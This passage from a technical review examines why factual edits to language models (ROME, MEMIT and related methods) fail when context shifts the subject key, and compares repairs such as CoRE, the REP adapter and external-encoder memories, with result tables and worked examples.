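The size of the weights is a poor substitute for measuring keys. In the same experiment, the norm of the edited matrix grew most in layer 4, from 170 after 1,000 edits to 212 after 10,000. Layer 4 is the lowest edited layer, so the edits can't move its keys.

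### Failures with the key in place or no key to compare

Some prompts depend on an edited fact without naming its subject. He et al. edited facts such as the country of the Burj Khalifa, then asked two-step questions such as which country has the world's tallest building. With the edit in layer 5, GPT-J correctly answered 79.7% of direct questions about the edited facts, but only 3.9% of the two-step questions. The two-step question doesn't contain the name "Burj Khalifa", so it has no subject token at which to compute β or insert k*.

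Moving the edit to layer 20 raised the two-step score to 10.0%, even though the score on direct questions fell to 28.1%. This is probably because the model identifies the building in early layers that come after layer 5, too late for an edit at layer 5 to take effect. The prompts also encouraged GPT-J to answer immediately, whereas a model that first writes "Burj Khalifa" in its reasoning produces the missing token itself.

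An edit can also fail by being too strong. When He and colleagues changed the first of two facts, the model sometimes gave the new first-step answer and stopped there. With the edit in layer 5, it answered 85 two-step questions correctly, and 121 once the researchers removed the first-step answer from the possible outputs. In the unedited model, the same removal changed the count by only four. These counts don't match the accuracies elsewhere in the paper, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. In these failures the edit did take effect on the prompt, but the model gave the new first-step answer instead of the answer to the full question, so moving k′ closer to k* could make the problem worse.

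A failure can also depend on text that was present during editing and is missing later. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, trained versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on whole passages and then asked about individual facts in them. Facts near the end of a passage were harder to recall than those at the beginning, with scores up to 38.3% lower for meaning and up to 56.0% lower for wording.

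Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that training ties each fact to all the text before it. If a model learns that Messi won the 2022 World Cup from a passage that starts with his date of birth, it may need the date of birth to recall the win. To test this, they put the original text back in front of the question, after checking that it didn't contain the answer. The probability of the correct answer recovered almost completely.

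This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and saw the effect. Text about Messi could also make the answer easier to guess, though, and running the unedited model on the same prompts would show by how much. Another experiment fits the explanation less well. When they trained on each sentence separately, later facts improved only slightly and the decline remained. They suspect that isolated sentences lose information, such as whom "he" refers to.

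None of these edits used ROME. The researchers fine-tuned one MLP module or trained small added matrices, so there was no k* from which a key could drift. Still, the result is a reason for caution when diagnosing a ROME edit by restoring text, because text before the question affects every later token, through every layer. If the new answer returns, the subject key may have moved back, or the restored text may have helped in some other way. Only replacing the key on its own can distinguish between these explanations.

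## Repairing the mismatch

When drift keeps an edit from taking effect on a prompt, an editor can compute the edit using more varied contexts, adjust the test-time key, or use keys other than the model's own states.

| Repair | What it changes | Cost | What it doesn't fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit under distracting contexts | The subject key and the target value | New prefixes and a longer search for each fact | New names for the subject, and contexts unlike the prefixes |
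| Add an adapter for keys | The test-time key | A trained module that stays in the model, and some locality | Failures that key drift did not cause |
| Take keys from another encoder | How the system finds an edit | A second model and a memory outside the weights | Deciding when an edit applies |

### Editing under distracting contexts

Park and colleagues, who built the CHED benchmark of misleading preceding sentences, also developed an editor called CoRE (Context Robust Editing). It keeps MEMIT's update formula and changes what goes into it:

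1. Write 15 prefix sentences for each fact, five each for the subject, the old object and the new object. For the Space Needle edit, these would be sentences about the Space Needle, Seattle and Paris.
2. Average the key at the last subject token over these texts.
3. Search for a target value that produces the new answer after every prefix, with an added penalty on differences between the model's hidden states.
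4. Write the key and the value into the matrix as MEMIT normally does.

The penalty is

(λ / LD) Σₗ Σᵢ<ⱼ ‖hᵢ(l) − hⱼ(l)‖²

Here hᵢ(l) is the hidden state in layer l after prefix i, L is the number of layers included, D is the length of a hidden state, and λ, which is unrelated to MEMIT's λ, sets the strength of the penalty. With 15 prefixes, the sum covers 105 pairs in each layer.

The model's value vectors varied more with the new prefixes than with MEMIT's usual openings, such as "The" and "Because". A target value fitted to such varied texts could depend on details of individual prefixes, so Park and colleagues add the penalty.

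The table shows the results of 1,000 edits as percentages. "Prefixes" means CoRE without the penalty. General ability is the average score on five tests that include exam questions and programming.

| Test | Llama 3, MEMIT | Llama 3, prefixes | Llama 3, full CoRE | Mistral, MEMIT | Mistral, prefixes | Mistral, full CoRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preceding sentence | 90.9 | 92.7 | 92.4 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 88.3 |
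| Names the old object | 46.4 | 49.8 | 55.4 | 50.5 | 58.8 | 63.0 |
| Hop word for the subject | 82.2 | 87.0 | 89.0 | 78.0 | 80.3 | 83.8 |
| Hop word for the old object | 72.7 | 80.1 | 83.1 | 71.0 | 74.2 | 79.8 |
| Hop word for the new object | 88.0 | 91.7 | 93.2 | 81.6 | 84.2 | 87.1 |
| Generalisation | 73.2 | 79.1 | 79.7 | 72.3 | 71.8 | 77.1 |
| Locality | 34.7 | 35.3 | 34.8 | 25.9 | 24.2 | 25.6 |
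| General ability | 47.1 | 47.6 | 47.6 | 45.8 | 45.1 | 45.3 |

When a sentence with hop words for the old object is present, CoRE's success rate is 10.4 points higher than MEMIT's on Llama 3 and 8.8 points higher on Mistral. This roughly halves the loss that the sentence causes. These results are the fairest test because CoRE's prefixes include sentences about the old object.

CoRE hardly changes locality or general ability compared with MEMIT, which already lowers locality considerably. Before editing, Llama 3 scored 48.1% on locality and Mistral 40.3%. With CoRE, they still score 13 and 15 points lower, respectively. On zsRE, CoRE improved Llama 3's efficacy, generalisation and locality by less than two points each.

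### A steadier target value or a better key

The distracting prefixes affect both the subject key and the target value, but the penalty affects only the target value. During the search, every prompt receives the whole candidate value. The penalty therefore favours values that later layers process in much the same way after each prefix, but it can't correct for a prompt that will receive only 60% of the edit.

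The gain from "prefixes" to full CoRE must then come from a better target value. With hop words for the old object, it accounts for 3.0 of the 10.4 points gained on Llama 3 and 5.6 of the 8.8 on Mistral. The rest could come from either the key or the value. One could separate their effects by computing the key from generic prefixes and the value from distracting ones, and then doing the reverse.

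A better target value can fix a failed edit without changing any keys. In the invented chat about bread, "Seattle" still scored 0.6 higher than "Paris" because only 60% of the correction reached the prompt. If a new target value raised the full correction from 4 to 6, "Paris" would score 0.6 higher with the same shifted key.

CoRE seems to lose fewer edits than MEMIT in a chat template because its new answers start out more probable, so fewer fall below the threshold, rather than because its key matches better. After hop words for the old object, moving the text into the template lowered success by 8.9 points with CoRE (from 93.8% to 84.9%) and by 12.6 with MEMIT. But the new answer's average probability fell by 8.0 points with CoRE (from 89.7% to 81.7%) and by only 6.7 with MEMIT, which suggests that CoRE doesn't make the edit less sensitive to the template.

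Park and colleagues suggest that CoRE also makes the model attend less to misleading words. Without a template, hop words for the old object received the most attention in 57.8% of sentences after CoRE edits, compared with 59.1% after MEMIT edits. This difference seems too small to explain much of the gain.

CoRE takes more work per edit than MEMIT because each fact needs its own prefixes, while MEMIT uses a shared set. After the edit, the model runs exactly as before.

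### Moving the test-time key

Yan and colleagues leave the edit alone and change the keys that prompts produce. Their Robust Edit Pathway (REP) places a small trained network, called an adapter, just before the edited matrix. It replaces each key k with

k̂ = k + g(k)·p(k)

The projection p(k) is a vector that moves the key. The gate g(k) is a single number per token that controls how much of that movement to apply. At test time, the adapter passes the original key to the matrix unless the gate exceeds 0.9.

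Yan and colleagues train the adapter on keys of the same subject under other names, contexts and templates. They don't show it the new answer. Training minimises a similarity loss and a consistency loss:

−|k̂ᵀC⁻¹k*| / ‖k̂‖ + α · MSE(k̂*, k*)

The similarity loss moves the altered keys towards high whitened similarity with k*. Yan and colleagues saw the adapter reduce this loss just by making keys longer, and dividing by the length of k̂ prevents that. The consistency loss, weighted by α, is the mean squared difference between k* before and after the adapter. It keeps the edit working on its original prompt.

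The similarity loss is lowest for keys that point along C⁻¹k*, rather than for keys that match k*. With C = diag(4, 1) and k* = (2, 1) as before, that direction is (0.5, 1). The adapter could therefore move a prompt's key to (1, 2), which has a share of 1.25, or to (0.5, 1), which has the same loss but a share of only 0.63. The absolute value in the loss causes another problem, because making a negative share more negative also reduces the loss.

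The paper describes the training as contrastive, which normally means that it also pushes unrelated examples apart, but the losses it gives include no keys from other subjects. They don't directly train the gate to stay closed for another landmark, so locality depends on the consistency loss, the threshold and whatever the gate happens to learn.

### What the adapter gains and what it costs

The table gives the success rate, in per cent, of ROME edits to Llama 2 7B on altered prompts from the adapter's training data and on new ones. Gains are in percentage points.

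| Altered prompt | Seen, ROME | Seen, with REP | Gain | Unseen, ROME | Unseen, with REP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other names | 61.0 | 88.0 | 27.0 | 62.6 | 75.5 | 12.9 |
| Shuffled tokens | 13.0 | 59.9 | 46.9 | 13.7 | 28.7 | 15.0 |
| Long text | 89.8 | 91.7 | 1.9 | 89.8 | 91.3 | 1.5 |

The unseen prompts are the relevant test because users will also enter names outside the training set. On these prompts, REP gains less than half as much on other names and about a third as much on shuffled tokens. The gain after long text is about as large as the variation between the three training runs.

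REP's largest reported gain, 66.4 points, is for EMMET on shuffled subjects that the adapter had seen in training. The gain on unseen ones was 26.0 points. The paper also reports a gain of 31.5 points for MEMIT on unseen shuffled subjects, but the scores it gives, 32.0% and 45.2%, differ by 13.2 points.

REP therefore helps most with new names, which no choice of prefixes can cover, and least with new contexts, where CoRE helps most. The two could complement each other, though their tests differ too much to compare the gains directly.

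The cost in locality depends on the model. Yan and colleagues report losses of at most 1.6 points on Llama 2, but the losses on Qwen2 are much larger:

| Model and editor | Unseen names, before | Unseen names, with REP | Locality, before | Locality, with REP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, ROME | 62.6 | 75.5 | 96.1 | 94.6 |
| Mistral 7B, ROME | 71.8 | 84.8 | 94.1 | 92.8 |
| Qwen2 7B, ROME | 62.7 | 75.6 | 95.6 | 91.0 |
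| Qwen2 7B, MEMIT | 74.8 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2 7B, EMMET | 70.5 | 89.2 | 92.5 | 76.4 |

With EMMET on Qwen2, locality fell by 16 points, almost as much as success on unseen names rose. If the gate opens for other subjects too, the adapter moves their keys towards the edit, which would explain the drop in locality.

On zsRE, REP also lowered success on the edit prompt itself, for example from 97.2% to 93.1% for ROME on Mistral. For ROME on Llama 2, REP raised success after unseen long text only from 68.3% to 71.2%, still about 19 points below success on the edit prompt.

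Each adapter trains for only ten steps, but it has to stay in the model and process every token. The gate's inner dimension is a tenth of the key's length. If each module has two linear layers, an adapter for Llama 2 7B has about 13 million weights, compared with 45 million in the edited matrix. That is a lot for one fact, and Yan and colleagues tested only single edits.

### Keys from a separate encoder

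A system can avoid drift in the language model's states by using a different model to look up edits. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) describes one such system, INLAY. It keeps the language model frozen and stores each edit as a row in an external table. The row's key comes from a sentence encoder, a separate model trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings.

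INLAY encodes each question and finds the closest row. A gate checks whether the match is close enough, whether it is clearly better than the next best row and whether the question concerns the same relation. If all three hold, INLAY raises the scores of the stored answer's tokens during generation. Otherwise the output is identical to the unedited model's. Adding an edit takes 5 to 15 milliseconds, and deleting its row removes the edit completely.

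The table shows single CounterFact edits. WISE is an editor that stores edits in a trained side memory.

| Model | Editor | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | ROME | 75.7 | 69.9 |
| GPT-J | INLAY | 87.1 | 82.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ROME | 55.4 | 94.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | INLAY | 87.8 | 82.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WISE | 85.5 | 100.0 |

INLAY handles rewordings better than ROME on both models, but some of the weight editors may not have been working properly in Singh's setup. In Singh's tests on Mistral 7B, ROME succeeded on only 28.5% of edit prompts, while Yan and colleagues measured 99.9% with a model from the same family.

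A locality of 82% is also low for a system that does not change the weights. The gate must have opened for many of the unrelated prompts, even though the table held only one edit at a time in these tests. With 400 edits to GPT-2 XL, requiring the best row to have a clear lead over the next best raised locality from 57% to 100%, but this check has no effect when the table has only one row.

Questions about other facts of the same subject are harder. On RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests an edit's consequences and the preservation of related facts, INLAY answered 17.0% of the preservation questions correctly on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 37.2% for the unedited model. Putting the retrieved fact in the prompt scored 40.8%, and this method also had the best overall RippleEdits score of those Singh compared, on both models.

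These tests don't show how well external keys work in a long conversation. If the system encodes only the latest question, such as "Which city is it in?", the encoded text doesn't name the Space Needle. If it encodes the whole conversation, the extra text can shift the encoder's vector, so a separate encoder may replace drift in the language model's keys with drift in its own vectors.

### Why the benchmarks can't test the gate

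Singh's main result is negative. INLAY could answer each question by reciting the stored edit, reasoning over retrieved text, or abstaining and answering as the unedited model would. Singh ran every available option on 1,689 questions from three datasets, each with the new facts in three formats, and checked which options gave the right answer.

An ideal gate that always chose the best option scored 78.74%, the same as a fixed rule of reciting the edit where possible and otherwise reasoning over the text. Their scores also matched in each of the nine combinations of dataset and format. Abstaining was never the only correct choice, because every question asked for the edited answer.

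On such questions, a gate can do harm only by staying closed. Singh then deleted the relevant edit from the table for about half of the questions. Abstaining became the only correct choice for 52 of them, and the ideal gate then scored 4.2 points higher than the fixed rule.

The conclusion applies to these question sets, but not to every editing test. CounterFact's locality prompts require an edit to stay inactive, and they exposed the weakness of both INLAY's gate and REP's. A comparison of gates should combine questions about edited facts with questions about unedited facts, including unedited facts about the same subject.

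### Learned keys under synthetic noise

*TANSAR* (Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) also uses external keys, but still looks them up using the language model's hidden state. It encodes each fact with a sentence encoder, subtracts the mean of all stored vectors and scales the result to unit length. A learned linear map converts the hidden state into a query. The stored keys are fixed, but a change in context can still move the query unless training has made the map insensitive to that change.

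To test how well such a memory distinguishes queries, they generated 4,096 artificial keys with 1,024 components each. Keys on the same topic shared part of their direction. A simulated paraphrase was a stored key plus noise with half the key's norm. A score based on the 32 best candidates perfectly separated stored and paraphrased queries from new queries on the same topics.

This result is encouraging but may be weak evidence about real drift. If the noise points in a random direction in 1,024 dimensions, almost none of it lies along any particular stored key. The query then keeps a cosine similarity of about 0.89 with the right key and gains little similarity to the others. A chat template may instead shift every key in a similar direction.

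The same simulations show how much similar keys interfere with each other when stored together. Each stored value has length one, and the table gives the average squared length of what the other entries add to the output when a stored key is looked up.

| Keys | 256 entries | 1,024 entries | 4,096 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 0.25 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Shared topics | 1.13 | 4.20 | 17.30 |
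| Shared topics, average subtracted | 0.63 | 2.57 | 10.17 |

Storing four times as many keys causes about four times as much interference, and similarity between keys makes it worse. The closest stored value was still the right one in at least 99.5% of cases, since the interference spreads over many directions. Overlapping keys would interfere less in ROME and MEMIT than in this memory, because those methods use an inverse matrix and this memory only adds its entries together.

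### Adding chat and long prefixes to the average

The most obvious repair is to include chat messages and long passages in the prefix set. The reasoning that follows is based on ROME's formula rather than an experiment.

Suppose a subject's keys form two clusters, one for plain text and one for chat, whose centres have equal whitened length and no whitened similarity to each other. The correction a prompt receives then depends heavily on the mix of prefixes used to compute the average key. With 45 plain prefixes and 5 chat ones, a prompt at the plain centre receives 1.10 times the full correction and one at the chat centre receives 0.12 times. With 25 of each, both receive exactly the full correction, even though the average key is far from both centres.

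The equal mix increases spill, the part of the correction that reaches unrelated text. If the two centres have zero similarity, the average squared share on reference text is twice that of a key from one cluster. If their similarity is 0.6 relative to their squared length, the increase is only 25%. That similarity is within the range that Yan and colleagues measured between original keys and keys after long text. An equal mix can therefore work well if the centres are fairly similar, whereas a few chat examples in a large set may achieve little.

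The template is more dangerous when it affects all subjects' keys in the same way. Suppose it adds the same third component to every key, and that this component is rare in Wikipedia. The plain key is (2, 1, 0) and the chat key is (2, 1, 1). Another subject's chat key is (2, −1, 1). C is diag(4, 1, 0.01) for Wikipedia and diag(4, 1, 0.505) for a mixture of Wikipedia and chat.

| Prefixes | Reference text | Share in plain text | Share in chat | Other subject in chat |
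|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Wikipedia | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Half chat | Wikipedia | 0.07 | 1.93 | 1.85 |
| Half chat | Half chat | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.40 |

When the key is estimated with chat prefixes and the covariance from Wikipedia, the edit depends almost entirely on the component that the chat template adds to the key. It nearly disappears in plain text and spreads to other subjects in chat. Adding chat to the text used to estimate the covariance limits both problems, but plain prefixes worked best here because the template hadn't moved the key in a direction that affected the edit.

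*SUIT* uses a step that is meant to protect unrelated facts but could also help in such a case. It computes keys for 10,000 entities, finds the directions that account for most of their combined size, and removes those directions from the subject key. If an editor computed the entity keys in chat, the removed directions might include the template's component, and drift along it would then have little effect on the edit.

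The choice of passage length also matters, because a 500-token passage may not move the key in the same way as a 20,000-token one. An editor could compute the key after passages of several lengths and check the edit shares between these keys before adding any to the average. If the shares are all close to 1, a single length is enough.

### Several keys for one fact

When clusters differ in size or direction, the editor can require the edit to work fully at each centre instead of at their average. Let the columns of K be the centres. If all of them receive the same correction r = v* − Wk*, the change to the matrix is ruᵀ, with

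u = C⁻¹K(KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹1

where the final 1 is a column of ones. This choice of u gives every centre a share of exactly 1 with the least possible spill on the reference text.

The two-component example shows the drawback. C is diag(4, 1), the plain centre is (2, 1), the chat centre is (2, 0.2), and an unrelated prompt has the key (2, −1). The last column is the average squared share on the reference text.

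| Edit written to | Plain centre | Chat centre | Unrelated prompt | Spill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain centre | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Average of both | 1.18 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Both centres | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The edit written to both centres applies the full correction to each, but also to the unrelated prompt. Because it must correct both centres equally, it can't depend on the second component, the only one that distinguishes the unrelated prompt. The conflict should be less severe in a real key, which has thousands of components, but adding a requirement can never reduce the minimum spill.

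This version still has rank one because every centre receives the same correction. If the layer must instead return exactly the target value v* at every centre, each centre needs its own correction, v* − Wkᵢ, and the rank can rise to the number of centres. This requirement also removes the ordinary differences between the layer's outputs in different contexts, which may not be desirable because the model may use those differences.

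MEMIT can do something similar without a new formula by treating each centre as a separate fact with the same answer. Similar keys are less of a problem when they share an answer than when their answers conflict. If one key receives half of the intended change, adding an identical key with the same target raises that share to two thirds.

However, a batch of 1,000 facts with four centres each contains 4,000 keys. The synthetic memory suggests how interference between facts could grow, though MEMIT's formula would reduce some of it. Using several keys per fact therefore makes most sense for a few important facts. Even then, the editor should first try one equally weighted average and compare both versions on new conversations, including questions about other subjects in the same chat template.
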